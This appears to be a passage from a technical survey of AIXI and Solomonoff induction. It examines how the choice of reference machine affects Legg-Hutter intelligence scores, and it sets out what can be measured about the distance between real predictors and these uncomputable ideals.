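The first example concerns a version of AIXI that runs for m rounds and has two actions, 0 and 1. It uses a reference machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each round. The environment receives the agent's action if that round's bit is 0 and the opposite action if it is 1. The rest of the program runs on an ordinary machine.

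All settings of the m bits are equally long, so they have equal weight. Whatever AIXI does in a round, it assigns equal probability to the environment receiving a 0 or a 1. Experience doesn't help, because each round's bit is independent of the earlier ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If an evaluator uses the same machine for the Legg-Hutter score, every agent gets the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior.

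They also call the machine unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result no longer holds if AIXI runs for more than m rounds on the same machine.

### The dogmatic prior

The second example makes AIXI follow any computable policy, even a very bad one such as "always do nothing". Leike and Hutter build an environment that responds exactly as AIXI's ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, its reward is 0 forever, which they call hell.

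The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary prior by ε/2, for a small number ε. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. With ε = 0.01, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.005. Only their ratio matters, so AIXI starts out about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell.

While AIXI follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it experiences can favour one part over the other, and the ratio between them is still 100 to 1 after a million rounds.

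If AIXI deviates from the policy in any round, it expects a 0.99 probability of no reward and, at best, a 0.0099 probability of a reward of 1 in every later round. Deviating is therefore worth less than 0.01. If AIXI obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same reward, which is what the ordinary prior expects the policy to earn. So AIXI obeys as long as that expected reward is above 0.01.

Suppose that the left lever pays 0.02 in every round and the right lever pays 1. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior in favour of the left lever, it can keep pulling it forever and miss 98% of the available reward. To break the habit, a trainer would have to make the left lever almost worthless. AIXI may try something else only when it expects less than about 0.01 from continuing to pull the left lever, because it then has little to lose.

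Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A policy that predicts only every third bit correctly earns an average of 1/3, which is far above 0.01. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy also earns 1/3, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin earns 1/2.

The trap fails if AIXI maximizes only the next reward. When it expects the prescribed answer to be wrong, it expects almost no reward for giving it, so the threat of hell gives it almost no reason to obey. AIXI deviates, finds that hell does not follow, and then predicts well. With a longer horizon, it obeys because it expects later correct answers to earn rewards that it would lose in hell.

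Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can trap Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, if their designer can choose the weights freely. The main exception is the class of finite environments without traps, where Hutter's theorem about self-optimising policies shows that a Bayesian agent avoids this problem if it plans further ahead as time passes.

### What the bad priors do to scores

The dogmatic prior lets us study AIXI's possible scores by looking at the scores of ordinary policies. Because future rewards are discounted, AIXI only has to copy a policy for some number k of rounds to do almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. There are finitely many histories of that length, and the policy's expected reward is above zero after each of them, so Leike and Hutter can choose an ε small enough to keep AIXI copying the policy for all k rounds. For any computable policy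 and any chosen margin, some version of AIXI comes within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

This applies to the worst policies too. An agent that minimises expected reward, the opposite of AIXI, has the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score. Its score is slightly above zero because even this agent gets reward in heaven, the environment that rewards every action. A table of its actions over the first k rounds is a computable policy with almost the same score. A version of AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that table copies it and so scores near the bottom of the ordinary scale, even though it is by definition at the top of the scale that uses its own prior's weights.

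An evaluator can get the same result by leaving AIXI unchanged and choosing a reference machine for the scoring that works against it. Hibbard had earlier sketched a way to do this, using an environment that stores a finite table of AIXI's behaviour and withholds reward whenever AIXI's action matches the table. Leike and Hutter need to know only AIXI's first action. In their environment, that action leads to zero reward forever, and any other leads to maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

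Finally, any computable policy can score as close as we like to the maximum on a suitable reference machine. We choose the machine whose prior makes AIXI copy that policy. AIXI has the highest score under this prior, and the policy scores almost as well. Even a policy of doing nothing can therefore get a nearly maximal intelligence score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine. Hutter co-wrote this criticism of his own measure, but in 2026 he, Genewein and colleagues wrote that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. The two claims are only partly compatible, because first principles may support halving the weight with each extra bit but do not determine which language to count the bits in.

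### How many bits a bad machine costs

An evaluator may reply that nobody would choose such a machine. They could make this precise by accepting only machines close to an ordinary one, meaning that each can run the other with a short interpreter, or compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of these interpreters for their two constructions. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K(U) is the length of U's shortest description of itself.

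| Machine | Extra bits to run it on the ordinary machine | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The right-hand column matters most for AIXI because it shows how much the bad machine lengthens the programs for ordinary environments. The increase is large for the indifference machine, which makes every ordinary program 1,000 bits longer if AIXI runs for 1,000 rounds.

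With ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is 6.6, so the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program after a 7-bit prefix, and no environment loses more than a factor of 128 in weight. Yet AIXI will follow an arbitrary policy on this machine as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. Lowering the threshold to one in a million requires a 20-bit prefix.

In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of the policy π and of ε. The descriptions of π and ε are short if the policy is "do nothing" and ε is a round number. The dogmatic machine can therefore be close to an ordinary one in both directions, so a small invariance constant is not evidence that AIXI will behave sensibly.

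A reference machine can disable an agent even when it leaves every program's length unchanged, so that the invariance constant is zero. Leike shows this for AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that runs only programs it can prove never overstate the reward they will earn. On his machine, every program first spends some time searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and outputs an impossibly high reward estimate if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. AIXItl therefore cannot prove that any program will never overstate its reward, so it rejects them all.

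All these machines were deliberately designed to cause problems, and the proofs do not show that a machine chosen for convenience would be as bad. Researchers have proposed several criteria for a natural machine, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that minor changes to its machine left the results of a practical test qualitatively the same. The proofs do rule out a general guarantee, and Leike and Hutter state that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

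### Why prediction is safer, and when it is not

A penalty of 7 bits would do little harm to Solomonoff induction. Over an infinite sequence, it raises the upper bound on total log loss by 7 bits and the bound on total squared error by 7 · ln 2 / 2, or about 2.4. If the source is deterministic, the number of wrong guesses is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine can raise that bound only by a fixed amount.

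A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it believes, so a false hypothesis loses weight even if the predictor starts 99% sure of it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior never gets that correction while it follows the policy the prior favors, because it doesn't take the actions that would test the false hypothesis.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) defends the usual practice in the field by arguing that the probabilities any two universal machines give to a string differ by at most a constant factor, however long the string is, and that theorists accept only results that hold for every universal machine. Solomonoff's error bound does hold for every universal machine once one allows for the constant, but a Legg-Hutter ranking does not.

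However, the bound is of little use for short sequences. Suppose that the constant is 1,000 bits and a test consists of 200 yes-or-no predictions. Assigning each answer a probability of 1/2 gives a total log loss of 200 bits, so a bound that allows 1,000 extra bits doesn't guarantee even that score. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short sequence and any continuation, there is a machine on which Solomonoff induction predicts that continuation. They suggest putting background knowledge in front of the sequence, in the extreme case all of science. The combined string would be so long that the choice of machine would hardly matter.

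*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why the effect of the reference machine depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge. If we fix a sequence of any length and then choose the machines, the complexities can differ by any amount. Background knowledge therefore limits the influence of a machine chosen beforehand, but not of one designed using that knowledge. Sterkenburg adds that even for two fixed machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

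A different response is to agree on one machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Researchers could still use their preferred languages by supplying interpreters, and with a well-chosen machine the constants in the theorems would be small. A shared machine would make results comparable between research groups, but it would not show that the ranking it produces is the right one.

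The choice of reference machine already affects tests of real systems. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) runs every program of up to thirteen instructions on one machine, calculates the exact Bayesian predictions, and scores language models against them. The descriptions are only tens of bits long. The paper warns that the invariance constant is not negligible at this length, so using a different universal machine could change the results.

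Switching reference machines can also add error for real systems that exact Solomonoff induction avoids. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors whose expected log loss, averaged over the training environments, is up to η bits above the ideal predictor's. If the test gives no environment more than C times its training weight, the extra error is at most of the order of log C + C · η. Switching machines can change an environment's share of the total weight by a factor of up to 4^c, because both its own weight and the total can change by a factor of 2^c. For the ideal predictor, η is zero, so only the logarithmic term of 2c bits remains. For an approximate predictor with c = 10, the second term is about a million times η, so a training shortfall of a thousandth of a bit could lead to an error of the order of 1,000 bits.

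The choice of machine also determines which predictors count as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method approximates it under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. The machine is designed so that, within those limits, it has time to run only that method.

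## Attempts to single out one reference machine

Changing the reference machine can reverse a Legg-Hutter ranking, so anyone who wants a single ranking needs a reason to prefer one machine. Researchers have looked for that reason in the machines' own structure, in what a fair test requires, in the evaluator's background knowledge and in data about the world. Some of these approaches narrow the choice, but none settles it, and several researchers argue that nothing could.

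### Simple machines and short compilers

An evaluator who wants to use the simplest universal machine as the reference machine already needs a reference machine to identify it. The simplest machine would be the one with the shortest description, but a description that is short in one language may be long in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues more generally that any set of probabilities counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest codewords.

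Compilers seem to offer a way to single out a reference machine, because they compare machines directly. Müller's idea, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, is that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. Müller describes a machine contrived to favour one string of a million random bits. The input 0 makes it print the string, and a 1 followed by any program makes it run that program as an ordinary machine would. The string has a probability of more than 1/2 on the contrived machine and about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary one. The contrived machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one, because the compiler has to contain the string.

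This test detects machines that contain a lot of arbitrary data, but not a machine whose bias takes few bits to state, such as one with a dogmatic prior for doing nothing. Its results also depend on which machines are used for comparison. Suppose someone scrambles every machine's output with the same complicated but reversible rule. A compiler between two of the original machines still works between their scrambled versions, so compilers within the scrambled family are as short as before. Compared with that family, the machines people call ordinary may be the hard ones to imitate.

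### A random walk through all the machines

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by using all the universal machines at once. The method resembles ranking web pages by how often someone clicking links at random would land on each.

The walk starts at any universal machine. Each step feeds the current machine one bit, and the machine's behavior on the rest of its input defines the next machine. If both bits would lead to a universal machine, a coin toss decides between them. If only one would, the walk uses that bit. From the contrived machine, the walk must go to the ordinary one, because after a 0 the contrived machine can only print its string. Getting back would take a specific sequence of about a million bits. In the long run, the walk should therefore spend far more time at ordinary machines than at contrived ones.

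If each machine's share of the time settled to a fixed value in the long run, the shares would form a stationary distribution. Müller planned to average each string's probability over all machines, using these shares as weights. The result would not depend on any particular machine.

However, he proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an infinite series of universal machines. The first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. Each machine turns into an ordinary machine if all the bits it reads are 0, and into the next machine in the series otherwise. The walk therefore leaves the series with probability 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The probability that it never leaves is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. The walk can reach the start of the series from any universal machine, so it eventually enters the series and stays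 in it forever, moving from each machine to the next. The long-run share of time it spends at any given machine is therefore zero.

Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller's example uses a reset word, a fixed string that turns every machine in the collection into the same base machine. With a ten-bit word, any ten steps of the walk have at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the base machine, so the walk keeps returning to it. But someone has to choose the word and the base machine, and the method was meant to avoid such choices.

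A second proof explains the failure better. Scrambling the outputs of all the machines leaves the links between them unchanged, so it cannot change their weights. Any string must therefore have the same probability as every string that some scrambling rule could put in its place. There are infinitely many such strings, so the probability must be zero. A smaller collection of machines avoids this problem, but its scrambled version is an equally good candidate and gives higher probability to different strings.

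Müller interprets scrambling as renaming. Someone who records the state of a gas can list the particles' positions or velocities first, and nothing about the gas makes either order correct. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His theorems prove this only for his own method, and he argues informally that it extends to all others. The informal argument is convincing for any criterion based only on which machines can imitate which, but a criterion could also refer to what the strings mean, for example by treating one part of an environment's output as a reward.

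### Symmetry between reward and punishment

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a symmetry criterion for choosing a reference machine. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, with negative numbers as punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image that is identical except that the sign of every reward is reversed. They call a reference machine symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image.

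Such machines are easy to build by starting every program with one extra bit, which determines whether the machine runs the rest as written or with all rewards reversed. An environment and its mirror image then have equally long programs. Shane Legg and Joel Veness had already used this bit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Suppose that a left-hand lever pays 0.6 and a right-hand lever pays −0.6, while in the mirror image the payments are swapped.

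| Agent | Original | Mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Learns to seek reward | about 0.6 | about 0.6 | about 1.2 |
| Learns to seek punishment | about −0.6 | about −0.6 | about −1.2 |

Alexander and Hutter prove that on any symmetric machine, every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, which corresponds to 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that if an agent starts to treat rewards as punishments and vice versa, its score changes sign but not size.

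Symmetry therefore gives the scale a meaningful zero, but some evaluators may not want the consequences. Deep Blue scores exactly 0 on every symmetric machine, even one that gives most of the weight to chess. It plays to win whether the environment rewards or punishes winning, so its scores in the two cases cancel out. Any system that pursues a built-in goal without responding to rewards during the test also scores 0, however skilful it is.

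Symmetry does not determine the order of the agents that do respond to rewards. Alexander and Hutter's construction can make any universal machine symmetric, including one that Hibbard's method has biased towards a chosen environment. Symmetry ties the weight of each environment to that of its mirror image, but does not constrain the relative weights of two unrelated environments. If two agents do as well in mirror images as in the originals, a change of weights can still reverse their order. An evaluator can add further symmetries, for example that swapping the names of two actions must not change the weights, but any universal machine can be modified to meet that condition too.

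Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no program can determine, for every agent, even whether its score is above or below zero. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

### What the evaluator already knows

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland, September 2026) focuses on what is accessible to a particular observer instead of trying to find a simplest machine. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. The paper defines an observer's "information vantage point" as a universal machine together with a tape, q, that holds everything the observer can look up. The tape might be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Because q contains interpreters for all the languages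 the observer knows, a program can switch to any of them by giving an address on the tape.

Solomonoff induction from this vantage point gives more weight to programs that are short when they can consult q. The main theorem compares it with a rival predictor whose code is p, on any data x:

loss of the ideal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x), up to a constant.

The losses are total log losses in bits, and the constant depends only on the underlying machine. I(p : x) is the information that the rival's code p contains about the data x beyond what q already provides. More exactly, it is how much the ideal predictor's loss on x falls when p is added to the tape.

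With p on the tape, the ideal predictor can run the rival as one of its hypotheses, so it does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant. Without p, the ideal predictor can therefore trail the rival by at most the benefit of adding p, plus that constant.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no answers that nothing in q helps to predict. A rival with the answers stored in its code loses no bits, while the ideal predictor loses about 1,000, and the theorem allows exactly that much. Now suppose the rival's code is a million bits long but contains only 50 bits of information about the answers. The older bound, which uses the length of the rival's program, allows the rival a lead of a million bits, while the new bound allows about 50.

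A second theorem limits how much information anyone can build into a rival. If a 200-bit program generates the rival's code from q, with or without random numbers, the expected information that code contains about the data is at most about 200 bits. Designers cannot do much better than the ideal predictor unless they know something missing from q.

The predictions also depend on whether the observer puts past data on the tape or at the start of the sequence to be predicted. After a long enough run of 0s in the sequence itself, the ideal predictor is almost certain that another 0 will follow. If the same 0s are on the tape and the predictor starts afresh, the probability it gives to a 1 never falls below a fixed minimum, however many 0s there are. The theorem applies in both cases, but it compares the predictor with rivals on the whole sequence in the first case and only on the new data in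 the second.

The theorem applies only to log loss, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rank agents. It fails if one counts wrong guesses instead. An adversary can construct a sequence on which the ideal predictor's every guess is wrong, while at least one of two rivals, one always guessing 0 and the other always guessing 1, is right at least half the time. These rivals contain almost no information about the data. The theorem also does not limit the reward an agent might miss. A dogmatic prior adds only a few bits to a predictor's log loss, so a bound on log loss cannot rule it out.

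The vantage point also depends on the observer and the time. The paper notes that the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, is easily accessible today but would have seemed inaccessible in 1960. Two evaluators with different vantage points may therefore weight the same environments differently.

### Learning the prior from data

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest in passing that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train a predictor or agent on all of it. Training teaches a network to produce directly the predictions that would otherwise require a Bayesian calculation. Common patterns in the data then take the place of short programs, so nobody has to choose a programming language.

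The suggestion addresses a weakness of the Legg-Hutter score, which averages over all computable worlds although people use AI systems in only one. But somebody has to decide which sources are interesting, and past data alone cannot show which tasks will come next. Ebtekar and his co-authors prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, showing that however many past tasks an evaluator has seen, every possible next task is consistent with them in equally many ways. A learned prior therefore relies on an assumption about the world, often a reasonable one, that future tasks will resemble the collected ones. The network's behaviour on new inputs also depends on its design, not just on the data.

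Another problem with a ranking based on a learned prior is that a high score may show only that the system and the prior were trained on the same data.

### Why there may be no neutral choice

Sterkenburg argues that such assumptions are unavoidable. He cites a theorem that choosing a universal machine yields the same class of predictors as directly assigning a positive weight to each hypothesis by some computable rule. Choosing a machine is therefore one way of choosing a prior, and is no more neutral than any other.

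In Sterkenburg's view, Solomonoff induction learns every computable pattern because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, not because it prefers simple ones. This holds for every universal machine, so it can't be a reason to choose one of them. Anyone who argues that one machine is the "most natural" needs a different reason, and he remarks that such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", which are assumptions about which patterns are likely.

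No predictor that a computer can run has even the general guarantee, because each one fails on some computable patterns. Given any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs whichever of the two symbols the predictor gives the lower probability, or either one if they tie. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on this sequence, although a copy of the program would predict it perfectly. Sterkenburg advises designers to work out what their method assumes and when that assumption is appropriate, instead of presenting the method as an approximation to a universal ideal.

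Ebtekar and his co-authors accept the mathematics behind this argument, but reply that their theorem makes no assumption about the data, because it compares the ideal predictor only with predictors that someone could actually write. This is a good defence of the ideal as a standard for prediction, but an evaluator must still choose what goes into q, and the defence does not establish which of two computable approximations is better.

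Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to judging software in isolation. He writes performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment where that behaviour succeeds or fails. A different interpreter can turn the same program into different behaviour, so a claim that f₁ alone is optimal has no objective content. Bennett calls this mistake computational dualism, by analogy with Descartes' theory that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) builds on the same framework and proves that all behaviours are equally complex without an interpreter.

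Bennett's argument works against claims about programs, but it is less damaging to the Legg-Hutter score, which measures a policy. A policy is already the behaviour that results when some hardware runs the program, or f₂(f₁) in his notation. The other machine, the reference machine that sets the weights of the environments, is still an arbitrary choice.

His own proposal is to describe the agent as part of its environment, using a fixed, finite vocabulary of facts, and to prefer the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. This need not be the shortest rule. He proves that no other preference lets an agent learn from fewer examples, provided that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally likely. The result is an upper bound relative to that vocabulary. An evaluator therefore still has to justify the vocabulary and the equal probabilities,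 instead of a reference machine.

### Publishing a ranking

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the reference machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. On this view, Hibbard's construction is a way to design specialised tests, such as a test of chess intelligence. However, no single result then measures general intelligence, and a developer can look for a reference machine that ranks its own system first.

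These positions lead to different instructions for someone who has to publish a ranking.

| Position | What to publish with the ranking | What critics can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Use a machine with short compilers | The machine, and the compiler lengths to and from common languages | Why those languages are the standard |
| No machine is natural | The encoding of actions, observations and rewards, as part of the test | Every choice of encoding |
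| Require symmetry | Scores measured from the zero of agents that ignore rewards | The order of agents that respond to rewards |
| Start from what the evaluator knows | A dated copy of the background information | What the copy contains, and whether a theorem about prediction supports a ranking of agents |
| Learn the prior from data | The data and the trained network | The choice of sources, and overlap with the systems' own training data |
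| Every prior is an assumption | The assumptions behind the weights, and the uses they suit | Whether the assumptions fit a given use |
| Software has no performance of its own | The hardware, interface and purpose for which each system was tested | Whether the result holds in another setting |
| There are many kinds of intelligence | Several rankings, each labelled with what its machine favours | Which ranking matters most |

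Some comparisons between agents do not depend on the choice of reference machine. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment of a finite test, and better in some, it scores higher overall whatever positive weights the machine gives those environments. When each agent does better in some environments, the publisher can report the weights at which their ranking changes. Readers who prefer a different machine can then work out their own ranking.

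## What can be measured of the distance to an uncomputable ideal

No program can calculate what Solomonoff induction or AIXI would do, so no one can calculate exactly how far a system falls short of them, even with an agreed reference machine. Evaluators can still find limits on the shortfall. For data of unknown origin, they may be able to show that a predictor is at least a certain number of bits worse than the best possible one, but they can't show that it is close. Data from a known program allow both a lower and an upper limit, which is why most tests of this kind generate their own data.

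### Limits from above

A program can approximate K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, by running all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn, and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). We cannot generally tell when it has, because shorter programs may still be running and the halting problem rules out any general method for deciding whether one of them will print x. Mathematicians call a quantity semicomputable if a program can approach it from one side in this way, even if no program can compute the remaining distance.

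Compressors give an upper bound on K much faster. If a compressor shrinks a file to 4 million bits and the program that unpacks it is 1 million bits long, the file's K is at most about 5 million bits. A predictor can be used as a compressor through arithmetic coding, which stores each symbol in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. The length of the compressed file is then within a couple of bits of the predictor's total log loss.

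These limits can be far too high. A general-purpose compressor such as gzip, which searches for repeated strings, cannot shorten the first million binary digits of π, so its limit is about a million bits, even though a program of a few hundred characters can print the same digits.

The errors do more harm when somebody subtracts one complexity from another. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes a popular measure of this kind, the normalised compression distance, which puts a real compressor in place of K. If C is the compressed length, the distance between two files x and y is

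[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bits separately and to 1,300 bits when joined. The distance is 300/1,200 = 0.25, so each file helps a lot in describing the other. All three lengths are upper limits, but the 300-bit difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit, since nobody knows which length is furthest off.

### Chaitin's limit

A lower bound on a file's complexity would show how much its compressor could still improve. If someone proved that the file above has a complexity of at least 4.9 million bits, its compressor would be within 100,000 bits of the best possible. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that no such proof exists when the bound is large.

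His argument starts from any consistent set of axioms for mathematics and a program that lists every theorem they imply. A second program searches this list until it finds a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than 20,000", then prints that x. This second program might be 10,000 bits long, including the number 20,000. If it ever found such a theorem, 10,000 bits would be enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. The axioms therefore prove no theorem of this form.

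Yet nearly every string of a million bits has a complexity above 20,000, because there are far fewer programs of up to 20,000 bits than strings of a million bits. Adding axioms raises the threshold only by about the number of bits needed to state them. For a corpus of billions of bits, nobody can prove that there is no description vastly shorter than the one today's best compressor produces.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by using data from a known source. If the evaluator makes a file by tossing coins, the chance that any given compressor saves more than ten bits on it is below one in a thousand. This bound follows from how the file was made, so it requires no proof about the particular file. More generally, when data comes from a known source, no predictor can have a lower expected log loss than one that uses the source's probabilities.

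### The universal prior from below

The universal prior M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a way to approximate it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. One runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ) to a total whenever a program of length ℓ has finished printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but the programs still running could add any amount up to their combined weight.

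The ideal's log loss on x is −log₂ M(x), so each program found that prints x puts an upper limit on that loss. For example, if a 60-bit program prints x, Solomonoff induction loses at most 60 bits on x.

Predicting the next symbol is harder because it requires a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising. Suppose the programs found so far give x a total of 0.004, half of it from programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 50%. When a 10-bit program that continues with a 0 finishes, the estimate drops to 40%. When a slow 8-bit program that continues with a 1 finishes later, it jumps to 66%. The estimate eventually converges, but at no stage is it known to be an upper or lower bound on the true probability.

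With noisy data, usually no short program prints the exact sequence, but Troiani and Murfet (2026) show in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that ordinary statistics can still limit the ideal's loss. For any Bayesian model that meets some technical conditions, the ideal's loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant, which covers the model's description and doesn't grow with the data. A typical model with ten parameters loses about 100 bits in learning them from a million independent observations. The ideal's loss therefore exceeds that of the best parameter values by at most about 100 bits plus a constant.

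### How uncomputable the ideals are

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place the ideals on a ladder that logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy:

- Rung 1 holds everything that a program can compute outright.
- Rung 2 holds whatever is limit computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it is as accurate as anyone likes, without telling when that has happened. Semicomputable quantities lie between rungs 1 and 2.
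- Rung 3 requires the same endless revision plus a halting oracle, an imaginary device that knows which ordinary programs halt.
- Rung 4 requires an oracle for programs that themselves consult a halting oracle.

The probabilities Solomonoff induction gives the next symbol are on rung 2. For agents, the table gives the rungs that Leike and Hutter proved are high enough.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Optimal to within a margin ε |
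|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an unlimited future, revised definition | 3 | 2 |

Choosing an exactly optimal action is one level higher in the computability hierarchy than choosing a nearly optimal one, because actions can tie. If the estimated values of two actions are 0.6312 and 0.6311 and still changing, the actions may turn out to be equally good, or one may stay slightly better. An agent that can accept a small loss doesn't need to know which is the case. It waits until the estimates are accurate enough and takes the action with the higher estimate.

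The original definition adds another rung because some programs in the universal prior stop responding, and it counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then everything ends, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by zero reward forever. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward. Their revised definition also counts rewards received before an ending, which corrects this choice and brings near-optimal AIXI down to rung 2.

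On some reference machines, near-optimal AIXI cannot be lower than the table shows, but exact AIXI might be. Exact AIXI cannot reach rung 1 on any machine, because it would then be computable. If it were, there would also be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent does anything else. In that environment, AIXI would come to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the true environment keeps some weight in its prior, so AIXI would expect more reward from deviating. This contradicts the fact that AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

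Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Near-optimal AIXI meets that condition after the repair. Leike also describes a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the agent that adds exploration to AIXI. An evaluator gains little from this, however, because a limit-computable answer comes with no error bound. Even after a year of computing, the evaluator could not tell whether the program had found AIXI's action or would still change its output.

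### Memorising AIXI's first actions

Leike and Hutter proved that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a table of AIXI's first k actions. Because the two policies agree for k rounds, their scores can differ only through later rewards. With a discount of γ per round, those rewards make up a share γ^k of the total weight, so the scores differ by at most γ^k.

With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the policy has to store 459 rounds, because 459 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.01. If each round brings one of only two possible combinations of observation and reward, the table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second, four for the third, and 2^458 for the last. Two is the fewest combinations that can still tell the agent anything, yet the table has about 10^138 entries, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

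Someone would also have to fill in the table. It is computable only because there are finitely many possible tables and one of them must be right. The proof gives no way to find the right one, and calculating the entries leads back to rung 2 or higher.

A gap in the score does not always reflect a gradual difference in skill. On one of Leike and Hutter's contrived machines, the first action decides almost the whole score, so no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

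### Sequences from known programs

An evaluator who writes the program that generates the data can set upper and lower limits on the gap between a model and Solomonoff induction. If the program is 60 bits long, the ideal loses between 0 and 60 bits on its output, however long that output is. A model that loses 200 bits is therefore between 140 and 200 bits worse than the ideal. A model that loses 40 bits is at most 40 bits worse, and may do better than the ideal on that sequence.

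Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train neural networks on such data. They designed a minimal programming language, BrainPhoque, with seven instructions for moving along a tape of memory cells, adding or subtracting 1, jumping, and printing. A generator picked instructions at random and ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, keeping up to 256 output symbols from an alphabet of 17. The networks learned to predict the next symbol from 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128). The team compared five designs, including Transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent type, each in three sizes.

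They estimated the ideal's loss from the lengths of the programs. With seven equally likely instructions, each one takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, so 30 instructions take 84 bits. Random programs contain a lot of waste, such as a step left followed by a step right, and deleting it often shortened them by a third, which would reduce the 84 bits to 56.

On 6,000 test sequences, every network beat this limit on average, and larger networks lost fewer bits than smaller ones. Beating the limit without seeing the program is an achievement, but the limit is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge. Many programs print the same output, and the ideal adds their weights together. If a thousand 56-bit programs print a sequence, the ideal loses only about 46 bits on it. Since even the weakest network beat the limit on average, we can't use it to measure how far the best network still is from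 the ideal.

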